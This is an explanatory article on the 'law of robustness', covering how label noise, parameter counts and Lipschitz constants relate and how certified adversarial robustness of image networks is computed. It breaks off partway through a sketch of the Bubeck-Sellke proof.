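# Lipschitz constants, label noise and the number of parameters a robust neural network needs

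## Noisy labels, parameter counts and smooth fits

The law of robustness is a theorem that relates the size of a machine-learning model to how abruptly its output can change. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectured it for a simple kind of neural network, and *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved it for a broad range of models. A neural network is a function that combines many simple units, or neurons, and whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function reproduces a set of examples. Real examples contain errors, and a network with enough parameters can reproduce those too. Under the theorem's conditions, a function that does this must change steeply somewhere unless it has many more parameters than it needs just to fit the examples.

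### Regression with noisy labels

The setting is regression, the task of predicting a number from other numbers. The training data are n pairs (x, y). Each input x is a list of d real numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image, and each label y is a number between −1 and 1. The pairs are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Two cases with the same x may still have different labels, so one splits the label into a part that depends on x and a part that does not:

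y = g(x) + z, where g(x) = E[y | x].

Here g(x) is the average label over all cases with input x, and z is the noise, which averages to zero at every x. The noise level σ² = E[Var(y | x)] is the variance of y given x, averaged over the inputs. No predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on fresh data, and g achieves σ².

Suppose photographs of cats should be labelled +1 and photographs of dogs −1, but an annotator records the wrong sign with probability q, independently for each picture. The average g of the recorded label y is then (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q for a cat and −(1 − 2q) for a dog. Since y² is always 1, the variance of the label is σ² = 1 − (1 − 2q)² = 4q(1 − q). A perfect annotator gives σ² = 0, while one who tosses a coin gives σ² = 1 and makes g zero everywhere. At q = 0.1, g is 0.8 on cats and −0.8 on dogs. It differs from the recorded label by 0.2 on 90% of pictures and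 by 1.8 on the other 10%, so the mean squared difference is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36, which equals σ².

If a network gives the same output for every cat, the best choice is 0.8, which leaves its error on the training pictures at about 0.36. To get a lower error, it has to give higher outputs for the cats with the right label than for the cats with the wrong one, although nothing in the pictures themselves separates the two groups. The network then fits below the noise level, which means that its mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε for some margin ε above zero. For example, a training error of 0.30 meets this condition with ε = 0.06. Interpolation is the extreme case, in which the network fits every training label exactly, so its training error is zero and ε = σ².

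The margin ε is needed because the noise in a finite sample may happen to be slightly smaller than usual, in which case the training error of g itself could be slightly below σ² even though g hasn't fitted any noise. For a fixed ε, the probability that g's error falls below σ² by at least ε shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Interpolating n data points means solving n equations, f(x₁) = y₁ through f(xₙ) = yₙ, for the parameters of f. Classically, n equations need about n unknowns. A straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points with different inputs, and a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n such points.

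Nearly the same count holds for neural networks. In a two-layer network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that fits any labels on any n distinct inputs. They pick a direction in the input space along which all n inputs have different positions. Each input gets its own neuron, with a threshold just to the left of that input, so that the neuron outputs zero for every input further left. Only one neuron is active at the leftmost input, so the label there fixes that neuron's output weight. Two neurons are active at the next input, but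 one already has its weight, so the label fixes the other. Continuing to the right solves n equations in n unknowns, one at a time, whether or not the labels are correct.

In practice people train networks that are much larger than this. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained as before. One network, a small version of the Inception architecture with 1,649,402 parameters, still fitted all the training labels, but did no better than guessing on unseen pictures. With the true labels and no extra measures against overfitting, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 86% of unseen pictures correctly.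 When they randomised only a share of the labels, their networks again fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, while the error on unseen pictures rose gradually with that share. So ordinary training does reach interpolation on noisy labels, and it can still produce a useful predictor.

This looked puzzling for two reasons. The first is that if about n parameters are enough, it is not obvious what the other million and a half are for. The second comes from statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of why a good fit to past data should carry over to new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory bounds the gap between training error and error on new data by the capacity of the whole class of functions the model can represent. In neural networks capacity grows with the number of weights,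 and for modern networks the bounds become so loose that they exclude nothing. A class that can fit random labels can fit any labels, so a good fit alone is no evidence that the network has learned the right rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the random-label experiments that large networks may well generalise, but that an explanation needs more than their architecture, such as the size of the weights, the geometry of the data or the behaviour of the training algorithm.

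Two lines of research address the puzzle, on double descent and benign overfitting, and the law of robustness came out of the same discussion. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) plotted test error against the number of parameters. The error falls, climbs to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again, a pattern they named double descent. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. In their setting, benign overfitting requires that the directions in parameter space that hardly matter for prediction greatly outnumber the examples, so that the noise can spread out over them. In *Memorize to Generalize*,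 Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) showed for overparameterised linear regression that, when the noise is small, the best predictions require a training error far below the noise level σ².

All of this concerns the average error on new inputs. A small figure by Belkin and colleagues points to a different property, smoothness. They fitted ten points on a line with a network of 40 random ReLU neurons and again with 4,000. Both curves pass through all ten points, but the larger network's curve looks smoother, and the size of its coefficient vector, on a common scale, drops from about 695 to about 159. The extra parameters could not improve the fit, which was already perfect, but they seem to have made the curve smoother.

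### Steepness

The Lipschitz constant makes smoothness measurable. For a function f it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With a single input variable, this is the steepness of the steepest straight line that joins two points of the graph. The sine function has Lipschitz constant 1. The parabola x² has none on the whole real line, since it gets steeper without limit. A "smooth" fit, in what follows, is one with a small Lipschitz constant, and it may have corners.

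Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and two training examples sit at 0.50 and 0.51 with labels +1 and −1. A function that interpolates them must drop by 2 over a distance of 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 200. Both examples may be cats, one of them with a wrong label. In that case g is flat here and the steep drop comes from the noise alone. Even a partial fit, with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5, needs a slope of 100. The required slope grows with more data. If n labels are coin tosses, about half of all neighbouring pairs have opposite labels. Since the gaps between neighbours add up to at most 1, some such pair must lie within about 2/n of each other. The slope there is at least about n, however many parameters the function has.

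Steepness matters in practice because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a model's answer wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding such changes, barely visible, for every sample they tried on every image network they studied.

Near neighbours with opposite labels, which can occur on the line, are very unlikely among random inputs in many dimensions. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions are almost at right angles when d is large, so the distance between them is close to √2. Bubeck and Sellke note that, as long as n is at most some fixed power of d, all n inputs lie at least 1 apart, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d. When the inputs are this far apart, a smooth function can fit every label, right or wrong. One such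 function has a tent over each training input, with its tip at the height of the label (pointing down if the label is negative) and its sides sloping to zero at distance 1/2. The tents do not overlap, and the function's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Bubeck and Sellke use a version of this construction with n(d + 1) parameters, because each tent needs the d coordinates of its centre and one number for its height.

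The network of Zhang and colleagues fits the same labels with far fewer weights, 2n + d. But it uses only each input's position along a single line, so the inputs are crowded together again. On the sphere of radius 1, those positions span an interval of length at most 2. With coin-toss labels, some two positions with opposite labels are therefore within about 4/n of each other, and the slope between them is at least about n/2. For 50,000 examples, the Lipschitz constant is about 25,000 or more, compared with 2 for the tents.

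### The price of a smooth fit

Most of the results on this subject hold only "to order". A quantity is of order √d if it stays between two fixed multiples of √d, say a tenth of it and ten times it, however large d becomes. "At least of order √d" requires only the lower bound. "Up to logarithms" allows a further error that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n, d or p, where p is the number of parameters. This allowance is mild because logarithms grow slowly. When a number goes from a thousand to a million, its logarithm doubles while its square root grows about thirtyfold. Such results describe how one quantity scales with another, but they are poor at predicting a figure for a particular network. In the version of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for a finite collection of functions, for instance, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant includes a factor of 1/100 that order notation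 omits.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj asked how much larger a two-layer network must be to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. They considered n random inputs in d dimensions, with coin-toss labels. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness is possible with about n/d neurons, one for every d examples. A smooth fit is easy with n neurons, one for each example, using much the same idea as the tents. Each neuron has about d weights, so the first network has roughly n parameters and the second roughly nd.

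Bubeck and Sellke show that, under conditions on the inputs and on the parameters, a function with p parameters that fits the noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithms. With 10n parameters, say, the constant cannot stay small as d grows. A smooth fit therefore needs about d times as many parameters as a rough one, and the tents, which in effect store the entire training set, are already close to the best one can do.

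Because of the extra factor of d, a network can be heavily overparameterised by the usual definition and still have far fewer than nd parameters. The Inception network on CIFAR-10 took 28 × 28 pixel images in three colours, so d was 2,352 and nd was about 118 million. The network had 1.65 million parameters, which is 33 for every training picture but only about a seventieth of nd.

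## What a Lipschitz constant says about adversarial robustness

A small Lipschitz constant limits what an adversary can achieve by changing an input slightly. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" when its score f(x) is positive and "dog" when the score is negative. If f has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input from x to x′ changes the score by at most L‖x − x′‖. The answer can flip only if the score moves by at least |f(x)|, so no change shorter than

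r(x) = |f(x)| / L

can flip it. This distance is the certified radius at x. With f(x) = 0.8 and L = 2, for example, the radius is 0.4. A change of length 0.3 lowers the score by at most 0.6, and the answer is still "cat". If L is unknown, any upper bound on it gives a valid, though smaller, radius. The radius guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, point out that a network which is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region.

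When a network interpolates labels of +1 and −1, |f(x)| is 1 and the certified radius is 1/L at every training input. The tents of the previous section have L at most 2, so their answer does not change within a distance of 1/2 from each training input. The small network of Zhang and colleagues has L of at least about 25,000 on 50,000 examples, so its certified radius is at most about 0.00004. If L is at least of order √(nd/p), as in the law of robustness, the certified radius at the training inputs is at most of order √(p/(nd)).

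A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and answers with the highest. Its output is a list of scores, and L now limits the Euclidean length of the change in that list. Suppose class i leads class j at x, and a change δ to the input moves their scores by u and v. Then √(u² + v²) is at most L‖δ‖. The lead changes by u − v, which is at most √2 · √(u² + v²) in size, with equality when one score falls by as much as the other rises. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this to derive the certified radius

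r(x) = M(x) / (√2·L),

where the margin M(x) is the highest score minus the second highest.

Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The first was a ResNet-56, a common 56-layer image network. Its margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2 / (0.07 × √2), or about 100. The other network had L = 1 by construction and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. So the ResNet's margin was 30 times as large, but it fell to zero within less than a third of the other network's certified radius.

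### Global, local and average slope

L is a global slope. For the functions neural networks compute, it equals the greatest length of the gradient over all inputs, including inputs unlike any in the data. The local slope at x is the steepest slope between points within some distance R of x. If this slope is at most L′, the certified radius is the smaller of R and |f(x)|/L′. The average slope is the mean length of the gradient over the input distribution.

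A function's global slope, local slope and average slope over the data can differ greatly. Take a function of one variable that equals −1 up to 1.4995 and +1 from 1.5005 onwards, with a straight line in between. Its global slope is 2,000, so the certified radius in the flat parts is 0.0005. Suppose all the dogs lie between 0 and 1 and all the cats between 2 and 3. Then no change shorter than 0.5 flips any answer, because the steep part is far from the data. This can be seen from the local slope, which is zero within 0.49 of every data point. Now suppose the dogs are at 1.49 and the cats at 1.51. The global slope is still 2,000 and the average slope over the data points is still zero, but a change of about 0.01 flips every answer.

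A small global slope therefore guarantees robustness when the margin is large, but a large global slope does not imply fragility, and a small average slope implies neither. A lower bound on L, such as the law of robustness, limits the radius that one can certify from the global slope, but it does not by itself show that adversarial examples exist near the data. They do exist for the network of Zhang and colleagues, which projects its inputs onto a single line. For training inputs on the sphere of radius 1, neighbours along this line are on average at most 0.00004 apart. Shifting an input along the line by the gap to its neighbour gives it the neighbour's output, which has the opposite sign half the time when the labels are coin tosses.

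Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the loss at each step for a network trained in the ordinary way. Replacing their computed upper bound on L with the steepest slope they found anywhere made the radius about 40 times as large. Using the steepest slope they found near each input added another 13%, and an actual attack succeeded with changes 1.8 times as large as that radius. These ratios are rough because the search may have missed steeper slopes. Still, they suggest that the main loss in this network came from the difficulty of computing L, and that the difference between global and local slope mattered little.

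### Rescaling the score

Multiplying f by 10 multiplies L by 10 but does not change any of the classifier's answers. The certified radius does not change either, since |f(x)| grows by the same factor. L alone therefore does not measure how robust a classifier is. Almost any decision boundary can come from a score f with L = 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves this for every two-class classifier whose class regions are closed sets, meaning that each region contains its own edge. One such score is the distance from x to the boundary, counted as positive on the cat side and negative on the dog side. However jagged the boundary is, this score changes no faster than x moves, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The average of that distance over the inputs, called class stability, does not depend on the scale of f.

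In regression, the labels fix the scale of the function. Suppose f interpolates labels of ±1 with L = 200. Dividing f by 200 reduces L to 1, but the outputs become ±0.005 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.99, hardly better than that of the zero function. The law of robustness requires an error below the noise level by a given margin ε, so one cannot avoid its bound on L by scaling f down.

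### Which changes count as small

A certified radius also depends on how one measures the length of a change. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that for images the norm of interest is usually ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A full-size CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. An adversary who changes every coordinate by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

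The Euclidean length of a change lies between its ℓ∞ norm and √d times its ℓ∞ norm. A score with Euclidean Lipschitz constant L therefore has an ℓ∞ constant of at most √d·L, and dividing a Euclidean radius by √d, here about 55, gives an ℓ∞ radius. The resulting radius is often far too small. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ has constant 1 in both norms. Only a function that responds equally to all coordinates, such as (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, has constant 1 in the Euclidean norm and √d in the ℓ∞ norm. L also depends on the units of the inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every distance is 255 times as large and L is 255 times smaller.

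### Bounding the constant of a given network

A certificate requires a guaranteed upper bound on L. The simplest method bounds each layer separately. Multiplying by a matrix W stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, and the ReLU never increases a distance. Since the layers act one after another, the product of their spectral norms is an upper bound on L. Szegedy and colleagues used this bound in 2013.

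The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than L. Suppose a network has one input and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and its output is K·ReLU(x) − K·ReLU(x). The output is zero for every x, so L = 0. But the first layer maps x to (x, x), which stretches distances by √2, and the output weights (K, −K) have norm √2·K. The product is therefore 2K, which can be arbitrarily large.

The product of norms is also too large in networks without such exact cancellation. It is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out, after the ReLU, as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed a simple case in which each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random. Even when the active neurons are chosen to maximise the stretch, each activation layer reduces it by a factor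 of about π, so with five weight layers the product is about 100 times too large. They also trained a network with ten layers of 20 neurons on data with two input variables, which allowed them to search a grid for the steepest slope. They found a slope of 17.1, while the product of norms was 19,248. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the product was 36 million, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about two ten-millionths. Scaman and Virmaux reduced both bounds by a factor of six to eight by treating neighbouring layers in pairs, but did not determine how far AlexNet's bound still was from the true constant. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, concluded that small Lipschitz constants could make networks robust but that the methods then used to compute them were too weak.

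Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is impractical. The network is linear on each of many regions, and its slope on a region depends on which neurons are active there. With m neurons, there may be up to 2^m combinations to compare. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

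Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a compromise called LipSDP. Consider two inputs that differ by Δx. The number that enters neuron i differs between them by some zᵢ, and the neuron's output differs by some aᵢ. Because the slope of the ReLU is between 0 and 1, aᵢ lies between 0 and zᵢ, which one can write as aᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 0. For a two-layer network, LipSDP gives each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and finds the smallest ρ for which

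‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ aᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

holds for every Δx and every choice of the aᵢ. For any real pair of inputs the sum is at least zero, so ‖Δf‖ is at most √ρ·‖Δx‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on L. Finding the weights and ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to the global optimum. For the cancelling network above, the smallest ρ is K², so the bound is K. This is half the product of norms but still not zero, because the inequalities allow the two neurons to respond differently to the same input.

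The computation took about 12 minutes for one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. LipSDP gives the tightest bounds among methods with a guaranteed polynomial running time, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), but it scales much worse than the product of norms. Researchers are developing variants that need less computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), which works with a random part of the matrix inequality at a time, reports a bound of 13.58 on a CIFAR-10 network in place of 35.45.

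These upper bounds are of limited use for checking the law of robustness, which gives a lower bound on L. L could be small even if its computed upper bound is 36 million. Checking a lower bound requires finding steep slopes, as in the later measurements on trained networks.

### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

One can also design a network so that L is at most 1 from the start. If no layer increases distances, neither does the whole network. The most common building block is an orthogonal matrix, which meets this limit without shrinking the signal because it leaves every length unchanged. With such layers, the product of norms is no longer a loose bound on L.

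There are several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. Penalizing the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix makes W approximately orthogonal. A second method makes W exactly orthogonal by setting it to the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. A third method changes the training step so that it moves W along the set of orthogonal matrices. Many of these networks also avoid the ReLU, because it discards the negative part of the signal, and instead sort the numbers in small groups or take absolute values.

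A Lipschitz constant of L = 1 certifies only a tiny radius if the margins are tiny, so training must enlarge them. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct class before computing the loss. The network then gets a low loss only if its margin is large enough to certify the radius c. If c is too high, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but gives every image the same scores.

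The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Robust test accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change of size up to ε, and is usually unknown. It is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack, because an attack may miss the worst change. *LiST* (2026) uses these two figures as lower and upper bounds on robust test accuracy.

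*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best certified accuracies of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Its network combines orthogonal matrices with fixed shifts of the image, and the trained versions have up to two billion parameters. The table gives accuracies as percentages, for image changes measured by Euclidean distance with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

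| Hu and colleagues: test set | Parameters | No change | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

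The lead over earlier work is modest at the same radii. BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025 also trained with generated images, reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% on CIFAR-10. The radii are also small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, shifts each coordinate by about two thirds of one brightness step. Covering the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius twelve times as large. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for radius 1. It certified 22.4% of the test images, and its accuracy on unchanged images was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the model trained for the smaller radius.

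Certified accuracy is limited partly by the amount of training data. Without generated images, enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unchanged images from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. Extra images help, although Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy. The choice of architecture is also narrower than usual, because the attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant and nobody has yet certified a transformer at comparable radii. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, however, network size was still a limit, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width grew from 1,024 to 4,096. Part of the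 shortfall may also come from the certificate, because global Lipschitz constants can understate a network's robustness. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists this among the limitations of its own method.

Randomised smoothing avoids the restrictions on architecture. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation s, a suitable transformation of the vote shares has Lipschitz constant at most 1/s, however steep the original classifier is. The method needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, and its robustness guarantee holds only with high probability because those runs give only an estimate of the vote shares.

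Arithmetic errors can invalidate even a deterministic certificate. A common method for computing a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the software for one method certified a network as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. Calculating the certificate exactly does not fully solve the problem, because computers run the network itself with rounded numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a program that computes them in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. He also showed that someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard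 radii. To fix this, he bounds the rounding error separately over the whole region of allowed changes.

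## The law of robustness and its proof

The law of robustness applies to a class of functions with p adjustable parameters, such as all the functions that one network can compute under different weights. Bubeck and Sellke prove it under four conditions:

- The n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs in d dimensions and labels between −1 and 1.
- The noise level σ² is above zero.
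- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry with some constant c. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant at most L, and every t ≥ 0, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where exp(a) stands for eᵃ.
- The parameters range over a set in p dimensions with diameter at most W, and moving them by a distance r changes the output at any input by at most J·r.

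Choose a margin ε and a failure probability δ, with nε² at least 9⁴·log(8/δ). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every function f in the class with mean squared training error at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε / (512·√c)) · √( nd / (p·log(60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) ).

The logarithms are natural, and the constants are those of the 2021 theorem as quoted in Peter (2026), *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*. W and J enter only through a logarithm, so they have little effect as long as they grow at most polynomially in n and d. The conclusion holds for all functions in the class at once, so it covers the trained function whatever algorithm produced it.

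In the journal version of 2023, Bubeck and Sellke have ε/σ in place of ε. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is then

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

Replacing ε with ε/σ matters when few labels are wrong. If an annotator flips 1% of ±1 labels, σ² is about 0.04 and σ about 0.2. A network that interpolates has ε = σ² = 0.04 but ε/σ = 0.2, so the newer bound is five times as large. With 10% of labels flipped, σ² is 0.36 and σ is 0.6. Interpolation gives ε/σ = 0.6, while a training error of 0.30 gives only 0.1. The bound must fall to zero as the training error rises to σ², because the average label g(x) has an error of about σ² and may be perfectly smooth.

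For a two-layer network with k neurons, p is about kd, so √(nd/p) is about √(n/k). Bubeck and colleagues had conjectured this bound, but for weights of any size.

The table shows the bound, without constants and logarithms, for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions with coin-toss labels and exact interpolation, so that ε = σ = 1. The last column gives the corresponding limit, 1/L, on the certified radius at the training inputs.

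| Parameters p | Parameters per example | Lip(f) at least about | Certified radius at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10⁵ | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Because of the square root, a hundred times as many parameters lower the bound only tenfold. At p = nd = 10⁶ the bound reaches 1, where it is no longer informative if the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. Any two inputs are then at most 2 apart, so a function that equals +1 at one input and −1 at another must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, whatever the number of parameters.

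With its constants restored, the theorem does not apply to this example of 10,000 training examples, because it requires about 44,000 when δ = 0.01 and ε = 1. Even with more data, the factor of 1/512 makes the bound very weak. If c, W and J are all 1, the bound exceeds 1 only when nd is more than a million times p. For a network with at least one parameter per example, that requires inputs with more than a million dimensions. Peter, whose version of the theorem has similar constants, notes that he did not try to optimise them. The table therefore shows only how the bound scales.

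Bubeck and colleagues tried to prove their conjecture by measuring the size of the whole set of two-layer networks, using tools from geometry, statistics and algebra. For general activation functions, they reached the conjectured bound only where n is about as large as d. Bubeck and Sellke instead start with a single function and ask how likely it is to fit random data.

### A fit below the noise level follows the noise

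Recall that each label is yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise. The error of f on example i is therefore

f(xᵢ) − yᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) − zᵢ.

Squaring this and averaging over the n examples gives

training error = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − (2/n) Σ zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + (1/n) Σ zᵢ².

The first sum cannot be negative. If the training error is at most σ² − ε, rearranging leaves

(2/n) Σ zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) ≥ ε + (1/n) Σ zᵢ² − σ².

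The average of zᵢ² is close to σ² in a large sample, so the right-hand side is close to ε. The error of f can therefore fall below the noise level only if f tends to lie above g where the noise is positive and below g where it is negative.

When the annotator flips 10% of labels, a network can lower its training error from 0.36 to 0.30 by moving each output 8.7% of the way from g(xᵢ) to the recorded label, since 0.913² × 0.36 is about 0.30. The average product of the noise and this movement is 0.087 × 0.36, or about 0.031, which is only slightly above the inequality's lower bound of ε/2 = 0.03.

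It remains to remove g. The function g does not depend on the sample, and the noise averages to zero at every input, so the average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero too. Bubeck and Sellke allow each of the two averages to fall short of its expected value by ε/6. The chance that a given one falls short by more is at most exp(−nε²/512). Otherwise,

(1/n) Σ zᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ ε/4.

The derivation uses the squared loss, because expanding the square produces the cross term between f and the noise. It also uses the bounds on the labels, which keep the averages close to their expected values. It has not yet used the smoothness of f, the dimension of the inputs or the number of parameters.

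### One smooth function is nearly constant

The next step is to estimate how likely a function f with Lipschitz constant L is to follow the noise if f is fixed before any data are drawn. Isoperimetry implies that the values of f typically lie within about L/√d of their mean. The function f(x) = L·x₁ on the sphere of radius 1 shows where the √d comes from. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so x₁² is 1/d on average and f is typically about L/√d in size. With L = 2 and d = 10,000, that is 0.02. The function reaches −2 and +2, but only on a tiny part of the sphere.

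The argument is shortest for coin-toss labels and exact interpolation. Suppose the mean of f is zero or below. (If it is above zero, exchange the two labels.) At each input with label +1, f has to exceed its mean by at least 1, and isoperimetry limits the probability of this to 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half the examples have label +1, and their inputs are independent, so the probability that f is right on all of them is at most about

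(2·exp(−d/(2cL²)))^(n/2).

When L is small compared with √d, this is of the form exp(−nd/L²), apart from constants in the exponent.

Even a very rough function matches n coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10,000 that is about exp(−6,900). With d = 100 and L = 2, the formula exp(−nd/L²) gives exp(−250,000). A smooth function is far less likely to fit the labels by chance because, on such inputs, it can hardly alternate between +1 and −1 as the labels do.

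For an approximate fit and general noise, Bubeck and Sellke split the correlation in two. First they clip f so that its values stay between −1 and 1, which can only reduce the training error and the Lipschitz constant. With m for the mean of f,

(1/n) Σ zᵢ f(xᵢ) = m · (1/n) Σ zᵢ + (1/n) Σ zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − m).

Since m is at most 1 in size, the first part is no larger than the average noise, which stays within ε/8 of zero except with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/512). This plays the role of the requirement that about half the coin tosses come up +1. The second part therefore has to make up at least ε/8. Each of its terms is the product of the noise, of typical size σ, and a deviation of typical size L√(c/d). The terms average to zero, so positive and negative ones largely cancel, and the average of n of them is typically of size

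σL·√(c/(nd)).

For this average to reach ε/8, it has to be about (ε/σ)·√(nd)/L times its typical size, leaving out c and the factor of 8. Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 version uses only that the noise is at most 2 in size, so σ does not appear. The probability that f follows the noise is then at most

2·exp(−ε²nd/(9⁴·cL²)).

The noise may depend on the input, so some kinds of picture may have more wrong labels than others. Peter's proof shows this by averaging in two stages. The first stage holds the input fixed. The noise then averages to zero and stays within a known range, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits how often its product with f(x) − m can be large. The second stage averages over the inputs and uses isoperimetry.

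The factor d in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) replaces isoperimetry with a concentration bound that holds for any distribution on a bounded region. The exponent in that bound does not contain d, so the rest of the argument gives a lower bound of order √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p).

A smooth function need not be nearly constant if the inputs form separate clusters. For instance, it could equal 0.8 on all the cats and −0.8 on all the dogs if the two groups of pictures lie far apart. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also allow mixtures, in which each input comes from one of k distributions that satisfy isoperimetry separately. The proof then subtracts the mean of f on each input's cluster instead of a single mean m. The noise has to average out within the clusters, which requires roughly k times as many examples, but the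 bound on the Lipschitz constant does not change.

### From one function to all of them

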